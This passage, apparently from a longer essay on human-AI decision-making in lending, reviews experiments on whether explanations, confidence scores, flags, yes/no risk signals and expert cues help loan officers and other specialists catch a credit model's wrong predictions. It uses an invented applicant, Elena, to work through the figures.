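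Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, came closer to presenting both sides. They tested people on knowledge, reading long documents and detecting deception. On questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed some participants its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. For a yes-or-no question, that amounts to an argument for each side.

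People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The model alone scored 37.7 per cent, a difference of less than one question out of 122. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. There may have been some benefit on the model's errors, but most of the gain came from accepting its right answers.

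Many of these questions had more than two possible answers, so a person could reject the model's wrong answer and still be wrong. A loan officer who can only approve or deny makes the right decision whenever they reject a wrong recommendation. Two-sided arguments might therefore do more for loan officers than for Xu and colleagues' participants, or they might make every case look balanced and lead officers to reject correct recommendations too.

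An AI assistant could also withhold its recommendation and respond to the officer's own reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 people who chose investment funds for an imaginary cautious investor. In one version, participants wrote down what they planned to buy or sell and why, and GPT-4o inserted comments into their text. In the other, GPT-4o recommended funds directly.

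Commenting on people's own reasoning led to slightly better portfolios and fitted more easily into how they made decisions. Direct recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less effort, and people were evenly split on which they preferred. The study was small, and it could not measure how often people caught a wrong prediction because investment has no single right answer. An officer using this design would write an assessment before seeing any advice, and so would have something to compare the advice with. Deciding first is not enough on its own, though. Everyone in the conversational loan experiment did so, and those with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the model was wrong.

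Xu and colleagues also tested giving people a narrower task. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and answered them, and people supplied their own answers to the parts on which it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts, though each figure comes from at most 30 questions. It did not rise on questions about deception. The researchers think this was because the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether the speaker was being deceptive. A loan file could be divided in the same way, into questions about whether both late payments belong to Elena, whether her income is up to date and whether her job is about to change. The officer would catch the error only if one of those questions concerned what the model had got wrong.

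## Do warnings and confidence scores direct attention to the right cases?

A loan officer has limited time, and most files contain no mistake. A good warning would let the officer spend that time on the files where a closer look might change the decision. It would only need to show which files were likely to contain a mistake, not what the mistake was.

### Four messages

Warnings differ in how much they narrow the search.

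| Message | What the officer might read | What the officer learns |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | This model can make mistakes | Some recommendations are wrong |
| Stated accuracy | This model is right on 90 per cent of applications | How many are wrong |
| Confidence score | Confidence in this recommendation: 70 per cent | How sure the model is about this applicant |
| Flag | This model often misjudges people who moved here recently | This applicant belongs to a group with more errors |

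The general warning and the accuracy rate are the same for every application, so they may change how often an officer overrides the model but cannot show which recommendations to override. General scepticism tends to raise RSR but lower RAIR. The accuracy rate is also based on past applications. If unemployment rises or the lender starts serving a new group of customers, the model may become less accurate, and the officer will see the old figure until someone measures accuracy again.

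A confidence score varies from case to case, so the officer can use it to decide which files to read closely. If the score is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 recommendations with a score of 70 per cent are right. A low score alone is not a reason to override, because a model that always recommends the answer more likely to be right is right at least half the time even on its least certain cases. Overrides raise accuracy only when more than half of them are of wrong predictions. To justify an override, the officer needs other evidence, such as a bank statement that contradicts the file.

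A flag can draw on knowledge that the model does not use. Someone might compare past predictions with borrowers' actual outcomes and find a group for which the model is often wrong, or notice that the training data contain few people of a certain kind. The system can then flag new applicants who fit either description, even when the model is confident.

Some wrong predictions get neither a low confidence score nor a flag. Suppose Elena has never paid late, but her file contains five late payments that belong to another customer. The model puts her risk at 39 per cent, when the correct figure is 15. Its confidence score for rejecting her is higher than it was at 23 per cent, because 39 is much further above the bank's cut-off of 20. The score is based on the same false entries as the recommendation, so a larger mistake in the record can raise it. Unless Elena also belongs to a group that the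 lender already knows to be a problem, her file will carry no flag and will look like that of any other applicant with a bad payment history.

Lenders will also find it easier to write flags for wrong approvals than for wrong rejections, which rarely come to light.

### When one flag in four is deserved

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, and a flag marks 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 180 of the 900 right ones. The flag is informative, because 25 per cent of the 240 flagged recommendations are wrong, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. But a flagged recommendation is still three times as likely to be right as wrong.

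| What the officer does | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Reverses every flagged recommendation | 60 | 180 | 78 |
| Checks the flagged files and reverses some | 45 | 30 | 91.5 |
| Checks all 1,000 files with the same skill | 75 | 150 | 82.5 |

The officer in the third row reverses three-quarters of the wrong recommendations among the flagged files and one-sixth of the right ones. The equally skilled officer in the fourth row reviews every file and lowers accuracy. Across all files, there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so an officer working without the flag must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one to raise accuracy. Among the flagged files, more than three times as likely is enough. The flag therefore helps mainly by keeping the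 officer away from files where an override would probably be a mistake.

It also saves work, since the officer reads 240 files instead of 1,000. But 40 of the wrong recommendations have no flag, so even an officer who judged every flagged file perfectly would reach only 96 per cent accuracy. If officers take a missing flag as a sign that the recommendation is right, they may miss errors they would otherwise have noticed. And an officer who finds nothing wrong in three out of four flagged files may eventually stop taking flags seriously.

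A lender's best response to a flag also depends on whether the model recommended approval or rejection. If a quarter of the flagged approvals and a quarter of the flagged rejections were wrong, Elena's bank would save money by reversing every flagged approval but lose money by reversing every flagged rejection. The bank could tell its officers to refuse a flagged approval unless they find a reason to lend, and to uphold a flagged rejection unless they find strong evidence that the applicant will repay.

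There is little direct evidence on how warnings work in lending. Belton and colleagues warned all participants in the FCA trial that the algorithm could make errors, so the trial cannot show what difference the warning made. Other loan experiments have tested accuracy rates, confidence scores and different ways of displaying risk, but not warnings that flag the kinds of applicant a model tends to misjudge. Most of what is known about warnings therefore comes from related study designs and from tasks other than lending.

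### Do people use a stated accuracy rate?

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises earlier experiments by Yin and colleagues in which people predicted, with a model's help, whether someone would want to see their date again. Participants who knew nothing about the model's accuracy agreed with it in about 75 per cent of their final decisions. Telling participants it was 60 or 70 per cent accurate made no difference, and telling them it was 90 or 95 per cent accurate raised agreement to only 80 per cent.

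If the stated accuracy is true, this much doubt leads to more mistakes than following the model would. A model that is 95 per cent accurate is wrong on about five cases in 100, but someone who agrees with it on 80 overrides it on 20. Even if those 20 include all five errors, the person gets only 85 cases right, ten fewer than the model. The stated accuracy also stopped making a difference once participants had seen, halfway through, how accurate the model had been on their own cases.

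He and colleagues suspected that people hesitate because they do not understand what an accuracy percentage means. They tested this on loan predictions with a model described as 75 per cent accurate, using analogies that compared this figure with the reliability of something more familiar. The first experiment had 281 participants. In the second, each of 248 people saw analogies from several domains, in case a person's attitude to one domain had distorted the first result.

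The analogies did not help people follow the model when it was right and override it when it was wrong. This was true even of people less comfortable with numbers, who might have been expected to benefit most. Successful analogies somewhat raised people's reported trust in the system but did not improve their decisions.

He et al. think participants hesitated because they overestimated their own ability to judge loans, but did not test this directly. If this explanation is correct, lenders would help loan officers more by telling them their own accuracy than by telling them the model's. An officer who wrongly believes they are right 85 per cent of the time gains little from learning that the model is right 75 per cent of the time. However, lenders would struggle to measure an officer's accuracy without outcomes for rejected applicants.

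### Confidence scores and the confident mistake

People respond more readily to a score for the individual case. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, participants followed high-confidence recommendations, including the wrong ones, much more often than lower-confidence ones. Cau and Spano did not record what participants would have decided alone, or how sure they were.

*Why not both?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 112 participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. They rated their confidence, saw the model's prediction and then answered again. The researchers chose cases on which the model was 75 per cent accurate, about as accurate as the participants were alone. The model's confidence was above 80 per cent in half of the cases and below 65 per cent in the other half.

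One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw the model's confidence. A third saw both of these and the model's recall for each income class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model identifies correctly. A fourth saw all of this and SHAP charts.

Accuracy improved most clearly when the participant was unsure and the model was confident. In these cases, people accepted more good corrections than bad ones, and the improvement was significant in every group except the one that saw recall without the charts. Seeing the model's answer made almost no difference when the participant was sure and the model was not.

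The cases where both were sure matter most for catching a confident mistake. In those cases, people who saw the charts became slightly less accurate than they had been on their own, so some must have given up a right answer. The researchers interpret this as mild overreliance, encouraged by an explanation combined with a high score. The evidence is limited because each person saw only four such cases and the group had about 28 members.

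Extra information also weakened people's response to the confidence score. Participants who saw only the prediction and its confidence reported about 19 per cent higher reliance when the model's confidence was high. In the groups that also saw recall or charts, reported reliance hardly varied with confidence, perhaps because participants had more to look at.

Showing officers a credit model's recall might also mislead them about which recommendations to doubt. A model might identify 80 per cent of the people who will default and still be wrong about half of those it rejects, because it also rejects many people who would repay. An officer reviewing a rejection needs to know how often the model's rejections are right, a measure called precision, which is easy to confuse with recall.

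Across many tasks, confidence scores have not been enough for people and AI together to outperform the better of the two working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no such effect for AI confidence or explanations.

One reason may be that people adjust how hard they work as well as how much they trust the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information, and they made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. This is reasonable if the scores are well calibrated, since confident predictions are then wrong less often, but it means that confident wrong predictions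 get the least scrutiny. In Elena's case, the officer would be least likely to check the five late payments when the model's confidence in them was highest.

### Does it help to show people the model's weaknesses?

A lender might do better to teach its officers where the model fails before they start work. An experiment outside lending, cited by *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offers some support for this. Rieger and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a dynamic control task, in which people manage a process that keeps changing. People doing such tasks can often see the effects of their actions quickly, but loan officers cannot.

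Letting people discover the weaknesses for themselves has had less encouraging results. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI that was right on 80 per cent of the reviews gave advice and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. Everyone judged ten reviews, went through a middle phase of eight reviews, and then judged ten more.

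The control group treated the middle eight reviews as ordinary ones. The other three groups had to debug the AI by correcting the highlighting where it seemed wrong and judging whether the advice was right. They then found out what they had missed. The advice was wrong on four of the eight reviews. One group saw the AI's failures first, another saw its successes first, and the third saw both in random order.

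The researchers expected people to get better at judging when to trust the AI. The table gives averages for the debugging groups before and after the exercise.

| Measure | All debugging groups, before | After | Failures shown first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Final accuracy (%) | 67 | 63 | 68 | 63 |

People accepted fewer of the AI's good corrections (measured by RAIR) and became no better at resisting its errors (measured by RSR). Acceptance of good corrections fell most among those who saw the failures first. Their RAIR fell by 14 points, while their RSR rose by only two. The sum of the two ratios fell from 1.02 to 0.91 across the debugging groups, whereas it should have risen if people had learned to recognise the AI's mistakes.

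The fall in accuracy was statistically significant in one test, but most of the other changes were not. More importantly, the changes in the debugging groups did not differ significantly from those in the control group. Tiredness could therefore explain some of the decline, since sessions averaged 51 minutes. The experiment is stronger evidence that the exercise didn't help than that it did harm.

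A loss of trust would not be surprising, since the 2023 paper on stated accuracy mentions earlier experiments in which people stopped relying on a system after they saw it make a mistake. The AI in the exercise was also wrong half the time, compared with only one time in five in the main task. He and colleagues designed it this way to encourage critical thinking without revealing how accurate the AI was. But participants already underestimated it. On average, they thought it had been right on about six reviews out of ten and that they had done slightly better themselves, when it had been right on eight.

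A bank that trained its officers on a folder of the model's worst decisions could create the same problem. Officers would learn that the model makes mistakes without learning how rare they are. Including ordinary cases in realistic proportions would correct this, though officers would need to read many more files to see the same number of errors. Teaching officers to recognise a specific kind of mistake, such as late payments recorded under the wrong customer, might avoid some of the general loss of trust, because they would know what to check.

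### Replacing the score with a yes or no

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) is the most direct test of how to present a model's uncertainty to people who work in lending. The participants were about 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States, with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 60 past applications to the lender Home Credit. The applications showed the loan size, the yearly payment, three outside credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their job.

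The first ten decisions were practice without AI. The other 50 came in five blocks of ten, in random order, with a different display in each block. Participants earned ten cents for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who had repaid on time or denying someone who had not.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 |
| The model's estimated chance of repayment, from 0 to 100 | 70 |
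| Whether that estimate was above 30 | 69 |
| Whether it was above 50 | 74 |
| Whether it was above 70 | 67 |

Specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with the yes/no signal at 50 than with the full score, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. They also decided about three seconds faster per application than with the full score. Their accuracy with the full score was not significantly better than with no AI. Approving everyone would have been right 66 per cent of the time, and always following the model would have been right 82 per cent.

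People do better when they see only whether the model's score is above 50, even though they could work this out from the score itself, because of how they combine the score with their own impression of the file. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 38 per cent chance of repaying, the model's estimate is 58 per cent, and the specialist averages the two. The average is 48 per cent, so the specialist denies the loan, although the model's estimate supports approval.

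Now the specialist sees only that the estimate is above 50. If applicants in that group have an average score of 75, the specialist averages 38 and 75, gets 56.5 and approves. An applicant who scored just above 50 therefore benefits from being grouped with higher scorers. The grouping puts an applicant with a score of 95 at a disadvantage, but usually doesn't change the decision. The specialist's average drops from 66.5 to 56.5, which still leads to approval.

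Grouping scores can also do harm. If the specialist's own impression is 20, a visible score of 95 brings the average to 57.5, and the specialist approves the loan. With the yes/no signal, the average is 47.5, and the specialist denies it. Whether the gains outweigh such losses depends on how often each kind of case occurs.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove a more general version of this argument. If a designer knows the person's own impression of a case, and the person combines that impression with the score incorrectly, some yes/no signal always leads to better decisions on average than the full score. The proof holds for any bias, as long as higher scores make the person more inclined to approve. In practice, the designer does not know the person's impression. Under certain conditions, the best threshold for the signal is then close to the score at which someone who knew only the score would switch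 from denying to approving.

That point was 50 in the experiment because both kinds of correct decision earned the same reward. The other thresholds did badly because they grouped applicants who needed different decisions. A "no" at 70 covers applicants with a score of 60, whom the specialist should approve, as well as those with very low scores, while a "yes" at 30 covers applicants between 30 and 50, whom the specialist should reject, as well as those with very high scores. Elena's bank already requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, so that would be its threshold, and the yes/no signal would be the same as the model's recommendation.

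The results fit the theory. When the model's estimate was between 34 and 66, specialists were right 66 per cent of the time with the signal at 50 and 58 per cent with the full score. When the estimate was above 66, they were right 78 and 75 per cent of the time, respectively. The signal therefore helped most when the score did not clearly favour either decision. It mainly reduced mistaken denials, from 15 per cent of decisions with the full score to 12 per cent with the signal.

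The gain over the full score is less certain than the gain over no AI. It falls from 4 points to 2.9 after adjusting for which applications each person judged. Among the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, who made up about two-thirds of the total, the gain was not significant at the 5 per cent level, and the adjusted gain was only 1.8 points. Dreyfuss and Hoong also report that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from simplified scores in fact-checking, so the result may not carry over to other tasks or participants.

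A lender could not have found the best display by asking its staff which one they preferred. When participants could choose what help they got for two final decisions, 69 chose the full score, 45 a yes/no signal and 35 no AI. Many of the 45 set the signal's threshold above 50. The best threshold may also differ from person to person. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's decisions to estimate how that person would respond to the three signals. They predicted that giving everyone the most suitable signal would add a further 2.5 points. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a second experiment that adapts the signal to individual loan underwriters.

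### Following the model is different from catching its errors

The specialists in this experiment saw only facts the model had already used, and once its score was known, their own impressions did not help predict who would repay. Their best possible strategy was to always follow the model, approving everyone who scored above 50 and denying everyone below it. This would still have been wrong on 18 applications in 100, but the specialists had no way to tell which ones.

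The gain therefore came from following the model more closely, not from catching its errors. The signal at 50 probably raised RAIR and lowered RSR. That is a good exchange when the model has all the information the person has. The signal would have looked like a failure in a study that measured only how often people rejected wrong predictions.

Some participants did not recognise that they had nothing to add to the AI's score. The signal at 50 raised accuracy over no AI by 4.2 points among those who believed more strongly that they could improve on the score, and by 7.4 points among the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if people who trust their own judgement more are less willing to take advice.

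The full score could be more useful than the yes/no signal when the officer has information that the model lacks. Suppose Elena's officer has just heard about her new permanent job. The full score shows a 77 per cent chance of repayment, three points short of what the bank requires, so modest good news is enough to justify the loan. The yes/no signal shows only that she is below 80. She could be at 79 or at 20, so the officer cannot tell whether the new job makes enough difference. Dreyfuss and Hoong said in 2025 that they were running further experiments in which people have private information, such as an interview that is not available to the AI.

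## Does giving people expert knowledge help them spot a wrong prediction?

An explanation lists what the model used, and a confidence score or flag identifies files that deserve a closer look. The officer still needs a standard for judging the model's reasoning. An expert-knowledge cue provides one from outside the model by telling the officer what experienced lenders have learned about risk.

Suppose the screen shows Elena's loan officer the cue that experienced lenders worry less about late payments around a job change. Elena changed jobs nine months ago, and both her late payments date from that month. The model adds 0.25 to her score for each late payment, regardless of when it happened. If the officer gives them half that weight, her score falls from −1.2 to −1.45 and her risk from 23 to 19 per cent, which is low enough to approve the loan. A feature-based explanation would have shown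 the officer that late payments added 0.5 to the score, but given no reason to think that was too much.

A cue to give less weight to late payments around a job change helps only if those payments predict default less well than others. Otherwise, it leads the officer to reject a sound recommendation based on weights the model learned from past loans. A lender could test the rule against its repayment records and, if it held, build it into the model, so the officer would no longer need the cue. Cues should therefore be most useful when the records lack the relevant facts, as with advice to ask whether an applicant's job is about to change. They are less useful when a record is false, because a cue about how to weigh late payments does not help the officer tell whether the payments were the applicant's.

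### Cues for inexperienced investors

In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), Dikmen and Burns had non-experts choose investments with the help of an AI assistant in a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend money to strangers through a website. Some participants also had access to knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified as important. These participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong.

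Dikmen's (2022) doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covers the wider project. Cognitive Work Analysis is a method for designing tools around the work people do. Its first stage maps what the work is meant to achieve and what constrains the people doing it. Dikmen used this map to find where expert knowledge could fill gaps in ordinary explanations.

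An online study asked 100 people how they perceived an AI that helped with credit approval. Adding expert knowledge improved some of their perceptions, though context also mattered. As in the FCA trial, these perceptions do not reliably show whether people catch errors.

The thesis also describes an investing experiment with 60 people. Some saw the expert knowledge on a separate display, some saw it inside the AI assistant, and some did not see it. Placement could matter because people may take knowledge shown inside the assistant as support for its recommendation, while a separate display keeps the experts' standard apart from the assistant's argument. As in the article, people who saw the knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong. In interviews, participants described several ways of using the assistant's advice in their decisions.

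The article and the thesis report different results for the other effects, and neither abstract explains why. According to the article's abstract, the cues lowered trust in the assistant and did not change overall investing performance. The thesis abstract reports better performance and only a limited effect on perceptions.

One reason may be that the experiment was small. If the 60 people were spread evenly over the three conditions, 40 had the knowledge and 20 did not. A comparison of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. A moderate improvement could easily show up in one analysis but not in another. The choice of measure could also matter, since profit and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

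The cues may also have made people reject good advice. Neither abstract reports how often people followed the assistant when it was right, but the lower trust reported in the article makes this plausible. Suppose an assistant is right on three loans out of four, and the cues reduce the share of wrong recommendations people follow by 20 percentage points. If the cues also reduced the share of right recommendations people follow by about 6.7 points, accuracy would not improve. The evidence therefore supports the claim that cues reduce overreliance, but it does not show that they help people tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

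### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

People who already have the expertise may not need a cue, only enough of the model's reasoning to compare with what they know. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with factory workers and radiologists. In both experiments, an AI gave each image a score from 0 to 100, with a score below 90 indicating a possible problem. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image where the AI had detected a possible problem.

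The 48 factory workers were from a Siemens plant in Switzerland and had almost 14 years' experience on average. They inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. The 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on five images in each experiment, and the last two columns of the table use that figure.

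| Participants and screen | Right predictions followed (%) | Wrong predictions overridden (%) | Mistaken overrides per person | Correct overrides per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5 | 86.4 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 98.6 | 96.9 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4 | 57.7 | 12.4 | 2.9 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 82.1 | 50.8 | 8.1 | 2.5 |

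Heatmaps helped the factory workers accept correct predictions and override wrong ones without spending longer on each board. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defective and faultless boards, rose from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Seventy-three per cent of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. This is much stronger evidence of people catching errors than any loan experiment has produced.

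With heatmaps, the radiologists' balanced accuracy also rose, from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, but they overrode fewer of the AI's errors. They found 90.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions both with and without heatmaps, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Senoner and colleagues credit the benefit of heatmaps to experts following right predictions and overruling wrong ones, but heatmaps increased correct overrides only in the factory. The radiologists' drop in correct overrides may be due to chance, since it rests on five X-rays and the paper gives no significance test for it.

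Even in the factory, most of the gain came from workers accepting correct predictions. On average, workers with a heatmap made ten fewer mistaken overrides and only 0.5 more correct ones.

The two tasks may differ in how much people can learn by looking closer. Once a heatmap draws attention to the right spot on a circuit board, a worker can see that a component is missing. A faint shadow on an X-ray may stay ambiguous even when a specialist looks straight at it, and a heatmap could make a harmless shadow seem more suspicious.

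Senoner and colleagues also gave the circuit-board task to non-experts from Mechanical Turk. Heatmaps raised the non-experts' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers, and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. The workers' knowledge of circuit boards therefore explains little of the benefit, which apparently came mostly from showing people where to look.

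### Do experts catch more errors than novices?

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific on a task where errors are harder to see. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of ability. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers. Each participant judged 20 responses without help and 80 with GPT-4's answer shown. GPT-4's answers were right 80 per cent of the time.

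The tutors followed 70 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers, and the people from Prolific followed 80 per cent. Going by the published accuracy figures, the tutors also followed fewer of its right answers, about 82 per cent compared with 89. Over 20 responses, the average tutor therefore rejected 0.4 more wrong answers than the average person from Prolific, but also 1.2 more right ones. With GPT-4's help, the tutors were 72 per cent accurate and the people from Prolific were 76 per cent accurate. Both groups did worse than GPT-4 alone.

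The tutors followed fewer of the answers they were shown, but there was little sign that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The share of right answers they followed was about 12 points higher than the share of wrong ones, compared with 10 points for the other group. Without help, the tutors were right 70 per cent of the time and the others 71, so their experience had not made them better at the task either. Everyone had worked through guidelines and examples of good praise before starting, which may have taught the novices much of what the tutors knew. But Chen and colleagues had no group without the guidelines, so they could not measure how much the guidelines helped.

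Experts in other fields reject good advice too. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice was more likely to mislead novices. It also cites a study by Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithms' advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

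Experts who see a model make mistakes early on can keep doubting it later. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a heatmap and a label from a simulated classifier. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year. Participants saw either the 19 correctly labeled pictures first or the 21 incorrectly labeled ones first.

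Trained people who saw the classifier's errors first trusted it less on average than those who saw its correct labels first, and their trust stayed low after it began to get everything right. Only 8 of these 27 people said their trust had grown. One noticed the improvement but felt that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous". Of the 28 trained people who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen, which matched what they had seen. Novices trusted the classifier whichever they saw first and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not recognise its errors.

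The experiment measured trust but did not ask people to make decisions with the classifier's help, and few real systems begin with 21 errors in a row. Still, loan officers might form the same kind of distrust with less justification. Unlike an entomologist, who can see that a label is wrong, an officer can see only that a recommendation differs from their own view. If the first few recommendations look odd, the officer may count them as errors before any borrower has had time to default, and go on to distrust a model that was right.

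### When experts doubt themselves instead

Loan officers who knew which loans they judge badly could avoid many mistaken overrides. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tests whether explanations can teach experts this. Its lending experiment recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance and analysed the answers of 152 after excluding inattentive participants. For each of 30 past Lending Club loans, half of which had ended in default, participants chose whether to predict for themselves if it was repaid or leave the prediction to an AI. One group first saw SHAP charts of how each of six facts generally affected the AI's predictions.

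Participants decided whether to leave loans to the AI without seeing what it would predict, so the experiment does not test whether explanations help people catch a wrong prediction. Explanations did affect how people judged their own ability, as participants without them overestimated their accuracy by 11.8 percentage points and those with them by 4.2. Participants with explanations also left more loans to the AI (59 per cent compared with 54), and the accuracy of the combined predictions was higher (66 per cent compared with 63).

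An experiment in which 149 German estate agents estimated apartment listing prices had similar results. The agents who saw explanations became less overconfident without becoming significantly better at pricing. They improved the combined result by handing over to the AI more of the apartments they would have priced badly. The average error, counting both the agents' and the AI's estimates, was about €184,000 with explanations and €335,000 without. The AI alone would have done better than either group, with an average error of about €114,000.

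In the lending experiment, confidence fell mainly among people who felt that the AI reasoned differently from them. They compared its reasoning with their own, much as an officer with an expert-knowledge cue would compare it with the cue, but they came to doubt themselves. In Dikmen and Burns's simulator, people with the cues trusted the AI less. The results may differ because the cues came from experts, while the finance workers had only their own opinions to rely on. If so, a cue could give a new officer the confidence to disagree with a model, whether or not the disagreement is justified.

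Explanations also made the finance workers less confident about loans that people judge well. These were loans that at least 70 per cent of people in a preliminary study predicted correctly without help. People were right about 80 per cent of the time on these loans, yet explanations lowered average confidence from 70 to 66 per cent. On the remaining loans, people were right only 46 per cent of the time, and confidence fell from 68 to 61 per cent. A loan officer who lost confidence in this way might make fewer mistaken overrides on hard loans but abandon some correct judgements on easy ones.

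### What a loan file lacks that a circuit board has

Senoner and colleagues leave finance to future research and note that heatmaps may not suit numerical and categorical data. Lending also differs from inspection in timing. When a worker inspects a circuit board, any defect already exists and is usually visible in the picture. But when an officer reviews Elena's application, some of what will determine whether she repays has not happened yet.

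With a heatmap, the worker can also check evidence that the AI did not create, by looking at the highlighted spot to see whether a component is missing. An officer who uses a SHAP chart to check the late payments in Elena's file finds only the same number, 2, that the model used.

The factory heatmaps also have the advantage of marking where a board differs from a faultless one. Lending has no equivalent of the faultless board, because applicants with identical files can have different outcomes. Nourani and colleagues note a related difficulty, that their results may be hard to apply where information is missing. Several predictions could each be right depending on the missing fact, so users may be unable to say what counts as an error.

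These differences limit how much expertise can help. With heatmaps, the factory workers judged about 197 of 200 boards correctly. People in the preliminary study for *Knowing (Not) to Know* judged only about 57 per cent of loans correctly, where guessing would have got half right. Even the lending specialists' judgement in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment added nothing once the model's score was known. If experienced lenders' judgement adds nothing to a good model when both use the same facts, a cue that passes on that judgement is unlikely to add much either. Working loan officers may also have outside information, which none of these experiments provided.

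The factory results apply best to checking documents, the part of lending that resembles inspection. Most participants in the FCA trial challenged the false data entry because they had a true profile to compare it with. A lender could give its officers a similar comparison by showing each influential entry next to the bank statement or payslip it came from. Elena's officer would then see another customer's name on the statement for one of her late payments, and could tell that the entry was wrong without expertise in credit risk.

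## Do working loan officers correct the model's mistakes?

In laboratory experiments, people judge old applications, with no applicant to call and none of an employer's money at stake. Even the lending specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study judged past files. Field studies of people who decide on real loans have more encouraging results. They suggest that loan officers can improve on a credit model when they have information it lacks, or when the reasons it gives don't make sense. Some of the same officers also made decisions worse, for example by overriding the model too often or by being lenient with people from their home town.

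### Better-aimed overrides

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's main reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, though the gain varied across the four combinations. In laboratory studies, people judging loans with a model's help have mostly done worse than the model alone.

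In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its errors. Lu also said that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons changed which recommendations they disagreed with, but hardly changed how often they disagreed.

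The figures in this example are invented, because neither the interview nor the paper's abstract gives the size of the real gain. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. Evaluators who don't see the model's reasons override 44 wrong recommendations and 36 right ones, which raises accuracy from 90 to 90.8 per cent. Evaluators who see the reasons override 56 wrong recommendations and 28 right ones, which raises accuracy to 92.8 per cent. A bank that tracked only the number of overrides would see it rise only from 80 to 84.

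Wang and colleagues also found that disagreement had a nonlinear effect on results, and Lu says that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

Evaluators whose way of making decisions differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more often, but this did not improve the joint result. That qualifies Hemmer and colleagues' finding that people add more to a model whose errors differ from theirs. Such differences give evaluators a chance to correct the model, but they still have to know when to insist on their own judgment.

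### When the reasons contradict each other

"Algorithm self-contradiction" helped evaluators disagree with the algorithm when it was wrong. Lu describes cases in which the facts the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent with each other or with the application. Two invented examples show what an officer might see.

Suppose Elena's bank adopts a larger model that uses dozens of facts, and the screen shows only the three that affect the score most. The model recommends rejecting an applicant called David Novak, and the screen lists his income (−0.5), his nine years in the same job (−0.4) and his low card use (−0.4). All three lower his risk, taking his score from −2.4 to −3.7, so none is a reason to reject him. Ten smaller contributions that the screen leaves out add 2.5, which raises his score to −1.2, the same 23 per cent risk as Elena's.

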